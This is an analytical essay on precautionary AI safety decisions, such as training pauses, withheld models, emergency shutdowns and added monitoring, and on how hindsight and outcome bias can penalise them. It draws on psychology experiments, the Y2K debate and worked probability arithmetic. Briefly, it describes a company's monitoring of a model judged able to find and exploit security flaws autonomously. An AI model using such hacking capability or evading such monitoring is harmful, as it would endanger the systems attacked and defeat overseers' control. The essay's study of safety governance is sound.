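# Protecting precautionary AI safety decisions from hindsight punishment

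## What is a precautionary AI decision, and how can it be punished afterwards?

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shelved a new AI model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). If by the autumn of 2028 rival companies have sold very similar models to millions of people and nothing terrible has happened, people may see the decision as prudent, or they may think OpenAI gave up a good product for nothing.

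In a precautionary decision, someone makes a sacrifice to reduce a possible harm before anyone knows whether the harm would occur. AI companies and the regulators who oversee them both make such decisions. They have to choose *ex ante*, before the outcome is known, but the people who praise or blame them usually judge *ex post*, once they know it.

### What companies and regulators do

The simplest precaution is to stop training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. When it was published, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

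A company can also withhold a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or restrict who gets it. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI first released the preceding version, GPT-6 Astra, only to businesses so that they could deal with weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had earlier restricted the release of its Mythos model.

An emergency shutdown is faster and cruder. After an incident in the summer of 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could restart. A regulator can also order a shutdown, including one for a service the public already uses.

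Finally, a developer can add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra *may* have a critical level of hacking ability, so it extended its monitoring from training and test runs to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the runs it covers.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

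"Critical" in that sentence is a technical term from OpenAI's safety framework. A safety framework is an AI company's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have them too. These rules center on capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place earlier, during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews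 the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides.

Under these rules, OpenAI gives priority to risks that are, among other things, either sudden or impossible to undo, and it makes little sense to wait for harm from such risks to show up. The framework also allows for the competitive pressure on a cautious company. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it first confirms that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The rules are also no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

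### Four possible results

The result of any precautionary decision depends on whether the decision-maker acted and whether the danger was real, meaning that the harm would have occurred if nobody had acted.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Acted** | Visible: delay, lost income, annoyed customers. Invisible: the harm averted. | Visible: delay, lost income, annoyed customers. There was no harm to avert, but nobody can see that either. |
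| **Did not act** | Visible: the harm, its victims, and any warnings that went unheeded. | Visible: a product on sale and the income from it. Invisible: the risk that the decision-maker ran. |

In both cells of the top row the public sees a bill and no disaster. The cells differ only in what would have happened without the precaution. That harm never took place, so nobody can count its victims or enter it in a company's accounts. To tell the two cells apart, someone has to estimate a counterfactual, that is, what would have happened had the decision been different. In the bottom row nobody needs an estimate to notice a disaster. (The table is tidier than life. Precautions sometimes fail, or only half work, and then some of the harm appears in the top left-hand cell as well.)

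Whether a precaution was needed is therefore a separate question from whether it was right. A precaution is *sound* if the evidence justified it at the time, including what the decision-makers knew and what they could reasonably have found out. It is *unneeded* if the harm would not have occurred without it. Many precautions are both. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and reliably prevents an accident that has a 10% chance of happening and would do $20 billion of damage. Going ahead has an expected loss of $2 billion (0.1 × $20 billion), twice the cost of the delay. The delay is sound, but there is a 90% chance that it will turn out to have been unneeded.

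More generally, if the harm has probability *p* and size *H*, and the precaution costs *C* and fully works, the precaution is worth taking on average when *pH* > *C*. This can hold even for a small *p* if *H* is very large, so someone who follows the rule in such cases will build up a record of mostly unneeded precautions. Nobody can estimate *p* confidently for most AI harms, and much of the argument about particular decisions is about its value. A precaution can also be needed but unsound, as when an executive halts a launch without evidence and happens to be right.

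A *false alarm* is a warning signal that turns out to have been wrong. Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is mistaken. Anyone who adopts such a rule accepts in advance that some pauses will follow false alarms. Reprimanding an engineer for one of those pauses because the flag later proved wrong would in effect abolish the rule.

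An alarm can also be correct while the need for the precaution stays unknown. By 1 September OpenAI had tested Astra further, and in *Path to Astra* it dropped the "may" from the August warning. The company now believed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The August warning was therefore right about the model's ability, but no test of the model can show whether anyone would have used that ability in an attack without the extra safeguards.

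### Who can punish, and with what

Hindsight punishment is a legal, financial, political or career penalty for how a decision turned out rather than how it was made. Investors can sell their shares, refuse the next round of funding, vote out directors or sue them. Customers can move to a rival, and those with a contract may claim compensation for a service they never received. Courts can award damages against a company or strike down a regulator's order. Politicians can hold hearings, cut an agency's budget or take away its powers. Employers can deny a promotion to the safety manager who recommended a delay, or give that manager less say over the next launch, without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

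Some losses of this sort are not hindsight punishment. If a customer needs a product now and leaves in the week of the delay, the company could have foreseen that loss and weighed it when making the decision. It is hindsight punishment if a board approves the delay, sees two years pass without an accident and then dismisses the person who proposed it, because only people's knowledge of the outcome has changed. The two kinds of loss are hard to separate in practice, since a share price can fall for either reason, but only hindsight punishment is unfair in the sense that matters here. The prospect of it also does harm, because it gives managers a reason to approve the next doubtful model.

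### The preparedness paradox and the year-2000 problem

A precaution that works can be harder to defend afterwards because its success makes the danger look exaggerated, an effect called the preparedness paradox. People who live behind a levee that has held for decades, for example, may come to think their land is safe from floods and build on it. Two biases can also make a precaution look unnecessary in retrospect. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once one knows it, and outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how things turned out.

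The usual example is the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900, and any calculation that crossed the date could go wrong. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for it. Opinions about the danger varied enormously beforehand. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* reproduces a June 1998 statement by Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, in which he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a worldwide recession. The Australian Treasury was calmer. According to the Canberra Times article *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, it thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, and pointed out that firms knew the exact date and could plan around it.

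The date passed with little disruption. On 6 January 2000 Rankin, in the column *Rankin On Thursday* (2000), was already replying to people who claimed that the bug had never existed and that computer consultants had conspired to invent it. Rankin held that the benefits of the work exceeded its costs. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), the Australian economist John Quiggin recalls that most commentators who were sceptical of global warming went along with the Y2K preparations beforehand, and became sceptical about Y2K as soon as nothing had happened. Official opinion differed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted".

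So far this fits the paradox well, but the paradox requires a real danger, and whether Y2K posed one is disputed. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged most of the spending "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". This can't be dismissed as hindsight, because Quiggin was already mocking the scare in print in 1999 and favoured "fix on failure", or repairing a system when it breaks.

Quiggin has two main arguments, which address different questions. One is about whether the Y2K work was needed. Countries that did almost nothing came through unharmed, which Quiggin's *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005) treats as clear evidence that people had overstated the risk. This argument has some force, though less than Quiggin gives it, because a country that did little may have depended less on old computer systems or may have been running software that its foreign suppliers had already repaired. Bennett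 also told the Senate that there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because many people were too embarrassed to talk about it, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But Bennett had led the campaign and was hardly a neutral witness.

The other argument is that the Australian government was content to spend $12 billion with essentially no proper research behind it. This argument is about whether the decision was sound, and it seems the stronger of the two because it would hold even if the danger had been real. Officials could have commissioned that research in 1998.

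Both camps may be right about different parts of the spending. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin notes that a 30-page American report claimed success for the repairs but also concluded that fixing systems only after they failed had been the right approach for small businesses. Quiggin adds that hardly anyone has changed their mind since, and that there has been almost no serious evaluation that could persuade them to. The Y2K repairs are therefore a weaker example of a successful precaution than their reputation suggests, but a very good example of an expensive decision that nobody can now judge, because so few people studied the risk beforehand or the results afterwards.

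### The opposite danger

Advocates of the Y2K work have argued that the lack of breakdowns proves the money was well spent. This argument is no better than the sceptics' claim that the money was wasted, because one would expect few breakdowns both if the repairs worked and if they were unnecessary. Accepting it would also be dangerous, because decision-makers could use it to justify any precaution at any price and never be held accountable.

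Excessive caution does damage, and some of it is as invisible as an averted disaster. A model that a company withholds might have helped someone find a drug or patch a hospital's software before criminals got in, but nobody will ever identify the patients it would have helped. Officials may be more likely to face blame for permitting something that kills people than for blocking something useful, so in some jobs the incentives probably favour too much caution already. Companies also have their own motives for citing safety. It is a respectable reason to give for a late or disappointing product, and hinting that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is.

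Giving immunity to everyone who acts in the name of safety would therefore be a mistake. The defensible claim is that nobody should be punished for the outcome alone. Decision-makers should still answer for skipping an easy test that would have settled the matter, overstating the evidence, or ordering a halt where a smaller measure would have been enough. They should also answer for keeping a precaution in place after the reason for it has lapsed. It helps to set an exit condition, which is a finding or date, fixed in advance, that ends the precaution or forces a review. When OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026, it promised, according to Beaumont, to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That sentence by itself gives no date, and no test an outsider could use to tell when training should resume.

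## How much does knowing the outcome change people's judgement?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. The effect seems modest when people estimate how likely an event was, and larger when they rate the person who made the decision. But most of the experiments concern someone who took no precaution and then had an accident. It is much less certain how people judge someone who took a costly precaution and then saw nothing happen.

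### How likely did it seem?

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a classic 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave Israeli students short passages about events they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to four possible results: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a final sentence that stated a different result to each group as fact, so three of them read a false result.

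Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events. In all 24 comparisons, readers rated an ending as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also affected how relevant they found the evidence. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In one version, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

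The students may have been right to change their minds, since the result of a war is evidence about how strong the two sides were. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and another 94 to guess the answers of students who hadn't known it. The ending should have made no difference to either group's answers, but it added 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second. Anyone who reviews an AI company's decision has a task much like the second group's.

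FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failures. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues (2021), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found *d* = 0.60. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means the average answer from people who knew the outcome was higher than about 73% of the answers from people who did not. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment about scientific results with 608 people and found *d* = 0.40.

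Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only *d* = 0.12. The other failed replication in the database, by Pinto (2024), also examined depressive symptoms and may belong to the same project, so counting it as separate evidence would be unwise.

The two main meta-analyses both found a fairly small effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. The effect varies a lot around these averages. The 1991 paper found that its size depends on how familiar people are with the task, and that quiz questions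 about almanac facts can make it unusually large.

### From a probability to a verdict

A small change in a probability can still reverse a decision if the estimate was close to the threshold for acting. American courts often judge negligence by a version of the *pH* > *C* rule, which compares the expected harm with the cost of the precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) built an experiment around this rule in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge all winter in case of floods. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

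Some students heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting before any flood. The others heard nearly identical testimony presented as a trial. In their version, the city had hired nobody, ice and a loose barge had jammed under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing the city. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

Before the flood, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. After it, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not having done so. Most of the second group therefore found negligence in a choice that three quarters of the first group had made themselves. For about half of the trial group, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways in which events could have gone differently. It made almost no difference: 56% of the students who heard the warning held the city liable,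 compared with 58% of those who did not. (Other methods of reducing the bias have done somewhat better, and a later section covers them.)

The experiment was small, and a rough calculation from its numbers gives a range of about 11 to 54 percentage points for the true gap. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, also invites people to look for someone to blame, and Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the format may have had some effect. They also point out that the first group may have been wrong instead, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. Even then, holding the city to the later judgement would be unfair, because the legal standard is what seemed reasonable beforehand.

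Knowing the outcome can also affect professional judges' judgement. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges with a case about a prisoner whom a court had penalised for his lawsuits. Each judge read one of three outcomes for the appeal and then said which of the three had been most likely. The judges tended to choose the one they had read. In later work, however, the same researchers found that knowing what a police search had turned up made little difference to judges' rulings on whether the police had good enough grounds for it. The law on searches is unusually detailed, which may have helped.

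### Good decisions with bad results

Hindsight bias changes people's estimates of probability, so *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested for outcome bias separately by telling participants the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and similar decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's thinking received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and -0.05 when he died.

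*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this case with 692 people recruited online and found a much bigger effect. The physician's average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, *d* was 0.77. The effect was probably larger partly because each student in the original experiment had rated both endings, and many remembered and repeated their first answer. Neither experiment included a group that read no ending, so the results don't show how much the deaths lowered the ratings and how much the successes raised them.

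The two sets of participants also disagreed about whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said the outcome should make no difference, though it had affected their ratings. When Aiyer and colleagues asked people whether they should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they showed the bias. A company that asks the public to ignore how a decision turned out is therefore appealing to a principle that many people reject. They have some reason to, since an outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision, but these participants already had all the relevant facts.

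Outcomes also affect whom people trust with the next decision, so someone can be quietly punished in hindsight by losing their say over it. Baron and Hershey asked 111 members of a class to imagine that a fellow student was choosing decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. In one version, the student first drew from a mystery deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. When both cards were red, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the student who lost had made the better choice, because drawing a black card from an unknown deck is a reason to switch, while the student who won had switched despite drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay.

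### When someone takes the precaution and nothing happens

Kamin and Rachlinski expect hindsight in the courts to make people spend too much on safety, because anyone who skips a precaution risks a lawsuit after an accident. A city that learned from the Duluth experiment would therefore hire the operator. The worry about AI companies is almost the reverse, that people will punish those who *do* take precautions. The usual experiments can't settle which pressure is stronger, because hardly any of them involve someone taking a precaution.

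Part of the result probably carries over. In Fischhoff's experiment, students generally gave lower probabilities to endings they thought had not happened. The probability of a Gurkha victory, for example, fell from 21% to 14% among students who read that the British had won. Fischhoff also describes a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, in which people forecast events and later tried to remember their forecasts. For events that did not happen, they remembered giving lower probabilities than they had. So after two quiet years, people will probably think a disaster was always unlikely, and *pH* will look smaller than it did. But in these studies nobody had tried to prevent the events. After a precaution, people could also explain the quiet by concluding that the precaution worked, and the main unknown is how much weight they give that explanation.

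Baron and Hershey came closest to testing the reverse case, in which caution turns out to have been unneeded. In one of their gambles, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and at 9.3, still clearly positive, if it would have won. His caution was equally sensible both times. Across four such comparisons, people rated the safe choice an average of 5.0 points lower when the gamble would have won, about half the 9.9-point gap between people who gambled and lost and people who gambled and won.

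Something similar happens with real money. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (*Why Blame?*, 2013) had one player choose between a safe payment and a lottery on behalf of a second player, who then divided a sum between the chooser and a third person. The second players gave choosers less when the rejected option would have paid more, even if the chooser had taken the safe payment. In both experiments, though, people learned exactly what the rejected option would have paid. Nobody can learn exactly what would have happened if a company had released a model it withheld, unless a rival releases something very similar.

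Another of Baron and Hershey's cases points the other way. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. The test has a cost and some risk, and it cannot change whether they treat at once, because even a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17%.

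| The physician's choice | Rating if she had no cancer | Rating if she had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the X-ray | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Did not order it | -1.0 | -9.3 |

The physician who ordered a useless X-ray for a healthy woman got the best rating of the four. Many participants probably missed the arithmetic and thought the X-ray was worthwhile. If so, the comparison is more relevant here, because they approved of what they saw as a reasonable precaution followed by no harm. Apparently they counted the woman's good health as a good result and did not count the X-ray as a waste. If people generally think this way, precautionary decisions may be safer from hindsight than their defenders fear.

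People are less sympathetic to the police. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry, in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal search. A search's legality does not depend on what it uncovers, but participants sided more with the person suing when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence. A search is more like an emergency shutdown than an X-ray is, because it burdens someone who did not ask for it and may complain. People might therefore forgive a company for delaying a product they have never seen and be harsher on a regulator that switches off a service they use every day, but this is a guess from two experiments about other things.

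Research on AI has not yet supplied the missing evidence. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews biases that could affect decisions about AI, but leaves it to future research to test whether they do. Some research on Covid-19 has tested whether people misremember their own early forecasts of infections, not whether they blame the officials who closed schools. In a direct test, which would not be hard to design, everyone would read the same account of a company that delays a model and the evidence it acted on. Some readers would learn nothing more, some would learn that no harm followed, and some would learn that a rival had released a similar model safely. Differences in how the groups rated the decision would show how large the penalty is, and whether it depends on seeing what would have happened without the delay.

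### Near misses

People also judge risky decisions too favourably when luck prevents a failure. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions. In one version the mission succeeded, and in another it failed. In a third, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, but the craft survived because it happened to be at the right angle to the sun. People rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed, although the manager made the same decisions in every version.

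Dillon and Tinsley also had people steer a simulated rover on Mars and decide when to drive through possible storms. Those who knew of earlier near misses took more risks. They seem to have taken the harmless outcomes as evidence that the storms were less dangerous.

Near misses therefore hurt cautious decision-makers indirectly. Suppose one company pauses over a dangerous capability while another carries on and avoids an accident only because an attacker makes a mistake. If outsiders treat the second company's luck as a success, the pause looks unnecessary. But in later research on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that a near miss can make people more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, rather than as one that did not happen.

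### Voters and prevention

Outside the laboratory, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US election returns with federal spending on natural disasters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness before one, even though each dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 or so of later damage. The study did not find that voters punished preparedness, but the lack of reward may still discourage it, since the money could go to things that do win votes. Hindsight may not be the whole explanation, because people who receive relief know that they have received it.

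In their title, Healy and Malhotra blame short-sighted voters. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show that voters who reason well could also produce too little prevention. In their model, politicians know more than voters about whether prevention is needed, and voters suspect that some politicians have other reasons for spending the money. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can lead to too little prevention.

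Suppose voters believe that 80% of politicians are honest and that 20% are corrupt and collude with the contractors who build flood defences. A serious flood threatens 10% of the time, and only the politician in office knows when. Honest politicians build defences when there is a threat, and corrupt ones always build them. If the defences work, voters never see a flood after they are built, so they cannot tell whether there was a threat.

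When voters see defences going up, they can work out how likely the politician is to be corrupt. Honest politicians who face a threat account for 8% of all cases (0.8 × 0.1), and corrupt politicians account for 20%. A politician who builds therefore has a 20/28, or about 71%, chance of being corrupt. A challenger has only a 20% chance, so the voters sensibly choose the challenger.

An honest politician who sees a real threat can predict all this, and one who cares enough about staying in office will build no defences. If the flood comes, the politician can spend money on relief without being suspected of favouring contractors, because everyone can see the damage. Once honest politicians stop building, defences become an even surer sign of corruption. Corrupt politicians who want to stay in office may then stop building too, in which case nobody builds defences.

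An AI company that announces a pause could face similar suspicion, since it may have commercial reasons for making its model sound dangerous. The voters in the example lack information but have made no mistake, so warning people about hindsight bias would not help. If someone the voters trusted could confirm beforehand that the threat was real, both kinds of politician would build for the same visible reason, and the chance that the builder was corrupt would fall from 71% back to 20%.

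## Does the absence of harm show that a precaution was a mistake?

The absence of harm hardly ever shows by itself that a precaution was a mistake, because a year without harm can follow either a successful precaution or an unneeded one. Some arithmetic shows how weak this evidence is and where a reviewer could find better evidence.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The rule given earlier, *pH* > *C*, assumed that the precaution fully works. Many precautions don't. Write *L* for the possible loss (the earlier *H*), *p* for the probability that it would occur without the precaution, and *e* for the share of it that the precaution prevents on average. Someone who does nothing has an expected loss of *pL*. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* for certain and still has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is the cheaper choice when

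*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

In an invented example, a company is considering a pause that would cost $200 million. It fears an accident that would do $20 billion of damage, and the pause has an 80% chance of preventing it, so *e* = 0.8. The threshold is $200 million ÷ (0.8 × $20 billion), or 1.25%. If the company's best estimate of *p* is 5%, the pause is clearly sound.

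If 100 companies face this choice and all of them pause, they spend $20 billion in total. About five of them face a real danger, and the pauses prevent four of the five accidents, which saves $80 billion. The other 95 companies each spend $200 million on a pause they didn't need.

Weather forecasters use the same rule. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise anyone whose protection costs a tenth of the possible loss to act when the forecast probability is above 10%. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who drop their work for an hour together lose about $60 at modern prices, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore call them whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to 90% of his calls may be false alarms. The villagers stopped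 coming when only about 67% had been false alarms.

Unneeded precautions do further harm if people stop listening to warnings. Roulston and Smith built a model in which people obey fewer warnings as false alarms become more common, so a forecaster may do better by waiting for a higher probability before issuing one. In the simplest version, the best threshold is about 58% even when protection costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5% when high-probability warnings are very uncommon and the public is impatient. A company that pauses its own training also doesn't need the public to obey it, but it does need its board to approve the next pause.

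### What people can learn from a quiet outcome

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact effect of seeing no harm. Suppose that a real danger always causes an accident if nobody takes the precaution. After a precaution and no accident, the probability that the danger was real is

*pe* / (*pe* + 1 − *p*).

The top line is the chance that the danger was real and the precaution stopped it. The bottom line adds the chance that there was no danger. In the invented example this is 0.04 ÷ 0.99, so the quiet outcome lowers the estimate from 5% only to about 4%. The result depends heavily on how good the precaution was:

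| Chance that the precaution stops a real danger | Probability that the danger was real, after no harm (5% beforehand) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

The more effective a precaution is, the less anyone can learn about the danger from the absence of harm afterwards. People who treat that absence as proof that there was no danger are in effect assuming that the precaution was useless. Even a reviewer who wrongly judged the pause by the later figure of 4% would approve it, because 4% is more than three times the threshold.

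In the table, the precaution either stops the accident completely or does nothing. If it would instead have reduced the damage from $20 billion to $4 billion, a real danger would have left $4 billion of visible damage, so the absence of damage would show that there was no danger. Reviewers therefore need to know whether a precaution prevents an accident or only reduces the damage, as well as how effective it is.

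This lack of feedback can keep a precaution going for too long. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) models someone who repeatedly chooses between a short path, which may have a snake on it, and a long, safe detour. The walker finds out whether the snake was there only by taking the short path. A perfectly rational walker may try the short path for a while, but after switching to the detour never goes back, because no new evidence arrives. The switch happens only after a bad outcome, when the walker overestimates the danger. An unneeded precaution can therefore last forever without anyone making a mistake in reasoning.

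### Twenty quiet decisions

A longer record is only slightly more informative, even in the unusually favourable case where investigators can always discover afterwards whether a danger was real, including when the precaution stopped it. They might find an attacker's failed attempts in a company's logs, for example. Suppose the company makes 20 independent decisions, estimating a 5% chance of real danger each time, and the investigators never find a real danger. If the company's estimates are right, the probability of such a record is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the true chance is 0.5% each time, the probability is 0.995²⁰, or about 0.90.

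The blank record favours the lower rate by about 2.5 to 1. A reviewer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at 72%. But the reviewer's average estimate of the danger in the next decision is still about 1.8%, which is above the 1.25% threshold, so the reviewer should approve a 21st pause. If the true rate were 5%, a run of blank results would have to reach 59 before its probability fell below one in 20. If the true rate were 1.25%, the run would have to reach 239.

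The evidence is usually weaker than this. If a precaution prevents 80% of accidents and leaves no trace of the ones it prevents, the probability of seeing no accidents in 20 cases is 0.82 at the higher rate and 0.98 at the lower one, so that result barely helps distinguish the two rates. The decisions may also not be independent. A company that uses the same tests on 20 versions of a model may be making the same mistake 20 times.

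Forecasters are in a better position, because their users can check after a season whether acting on the forecasts helped. Roulston and Smith dislike the phrase "false alarm rate" because it encourages people to think they can evaluate a single probability forecast. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which is about assessing language models' decisions, similarly argues that outcomes directly measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. For the worst AI accidents, nobody has enough information to learn those probabilities.

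The record of people who take no precautions can be even more misleading. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes two imaginary civilisations, one that deflects asteroids and one that ignores them. Whenever the second civilisation looks back, its policy will seem to have worked, because an impact would have left nobody to look back. This applies fully only to disasters that kill all the witnesses, and a large cyberattack would leave many alive.

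### When the outcome is evidence about the decision

Reviewers should still pay some attention to outcomes. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its result. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised earlier research for failing to establish that such judgements are biased. Lipshitz objected that their case relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of inferring A from B because A implies B. Here that presumably means inferring a bad decision from a bad result. The probabilistic version can be valid, however, because if bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, though perhaps not much if bad decisions are rare.

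Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, sensibly sum up the debate by saying that people are biased only to the degree that they give the outcome too much weight. In their survey, people who thought the 2012 Games had gone better also thought more highly of the decision seven years earlier to hold them in London. Some of that may be reasonable, since a well-run Games suggests that the city's plan was good.

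Baron and Hershey's 1988 paper described two legitimate uses of outcomes. People can learn probabilities from a series of similar decisions, as in the 20 pauses. They can also use an outcome as a clue to what the decision-maker knew, which is most useful when the decision-maker has a lot of private information and a motive to deceive. AI companies often have both, so outsiders have a fair reason to look at how a company's decisions turn out. They have less reason to do so if the company publishes its evidence.

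A bad outcome can be much stronger evidence of a bad decision than the absence of harm is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful launch has a 1% chance of ending in disaster and a careless one has a 10% chance. A disaster then multiplies the odds that the launch was careless by ten, which is a good reason to investigate it. Now compare a company that paused over a 5% risk of harm with one that panicked and paused over a 0.1% risk. If pausing cuts the risk by 80%, no harm follows 99% of the time in the first case and 99.98% of the time in the second. Seeing no harm therefore raises the odds that a company panicked by only about 1%, which is almost no reason to investigate the pause.

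Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, found outcome bias even when people could observe others' effort perfectly. They also found that having independent third parties judge instead did not solve the problem.

### Later tests and rival models

Further tests of a withheld model can be much more informative than a year without harm. If a good test shows that the model could never have carried out the attack the company feared, the pause was unneeded. But the decision to pause was unsound only if the company could have run the test beforehand. In *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, Krueger (2020) likewise judges decisions only by the information that decision-makers had or failed to obtain, which rules out a test invented a year later.

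A rival's release of an equally capable model is informative because it shows what happens without the precaution. One harmless release would prove that there was no danger only if a real danger always caused an accident. More realistically, a real danger might have a 50% chance of causing visible harm within a year. One harmless release would then lower the estimated probability of danger from 5% to 2.6%, and three independent ones would lower it to about 0.7%, below the threshold. The company's own year without visible harm lowered it only to 4%.

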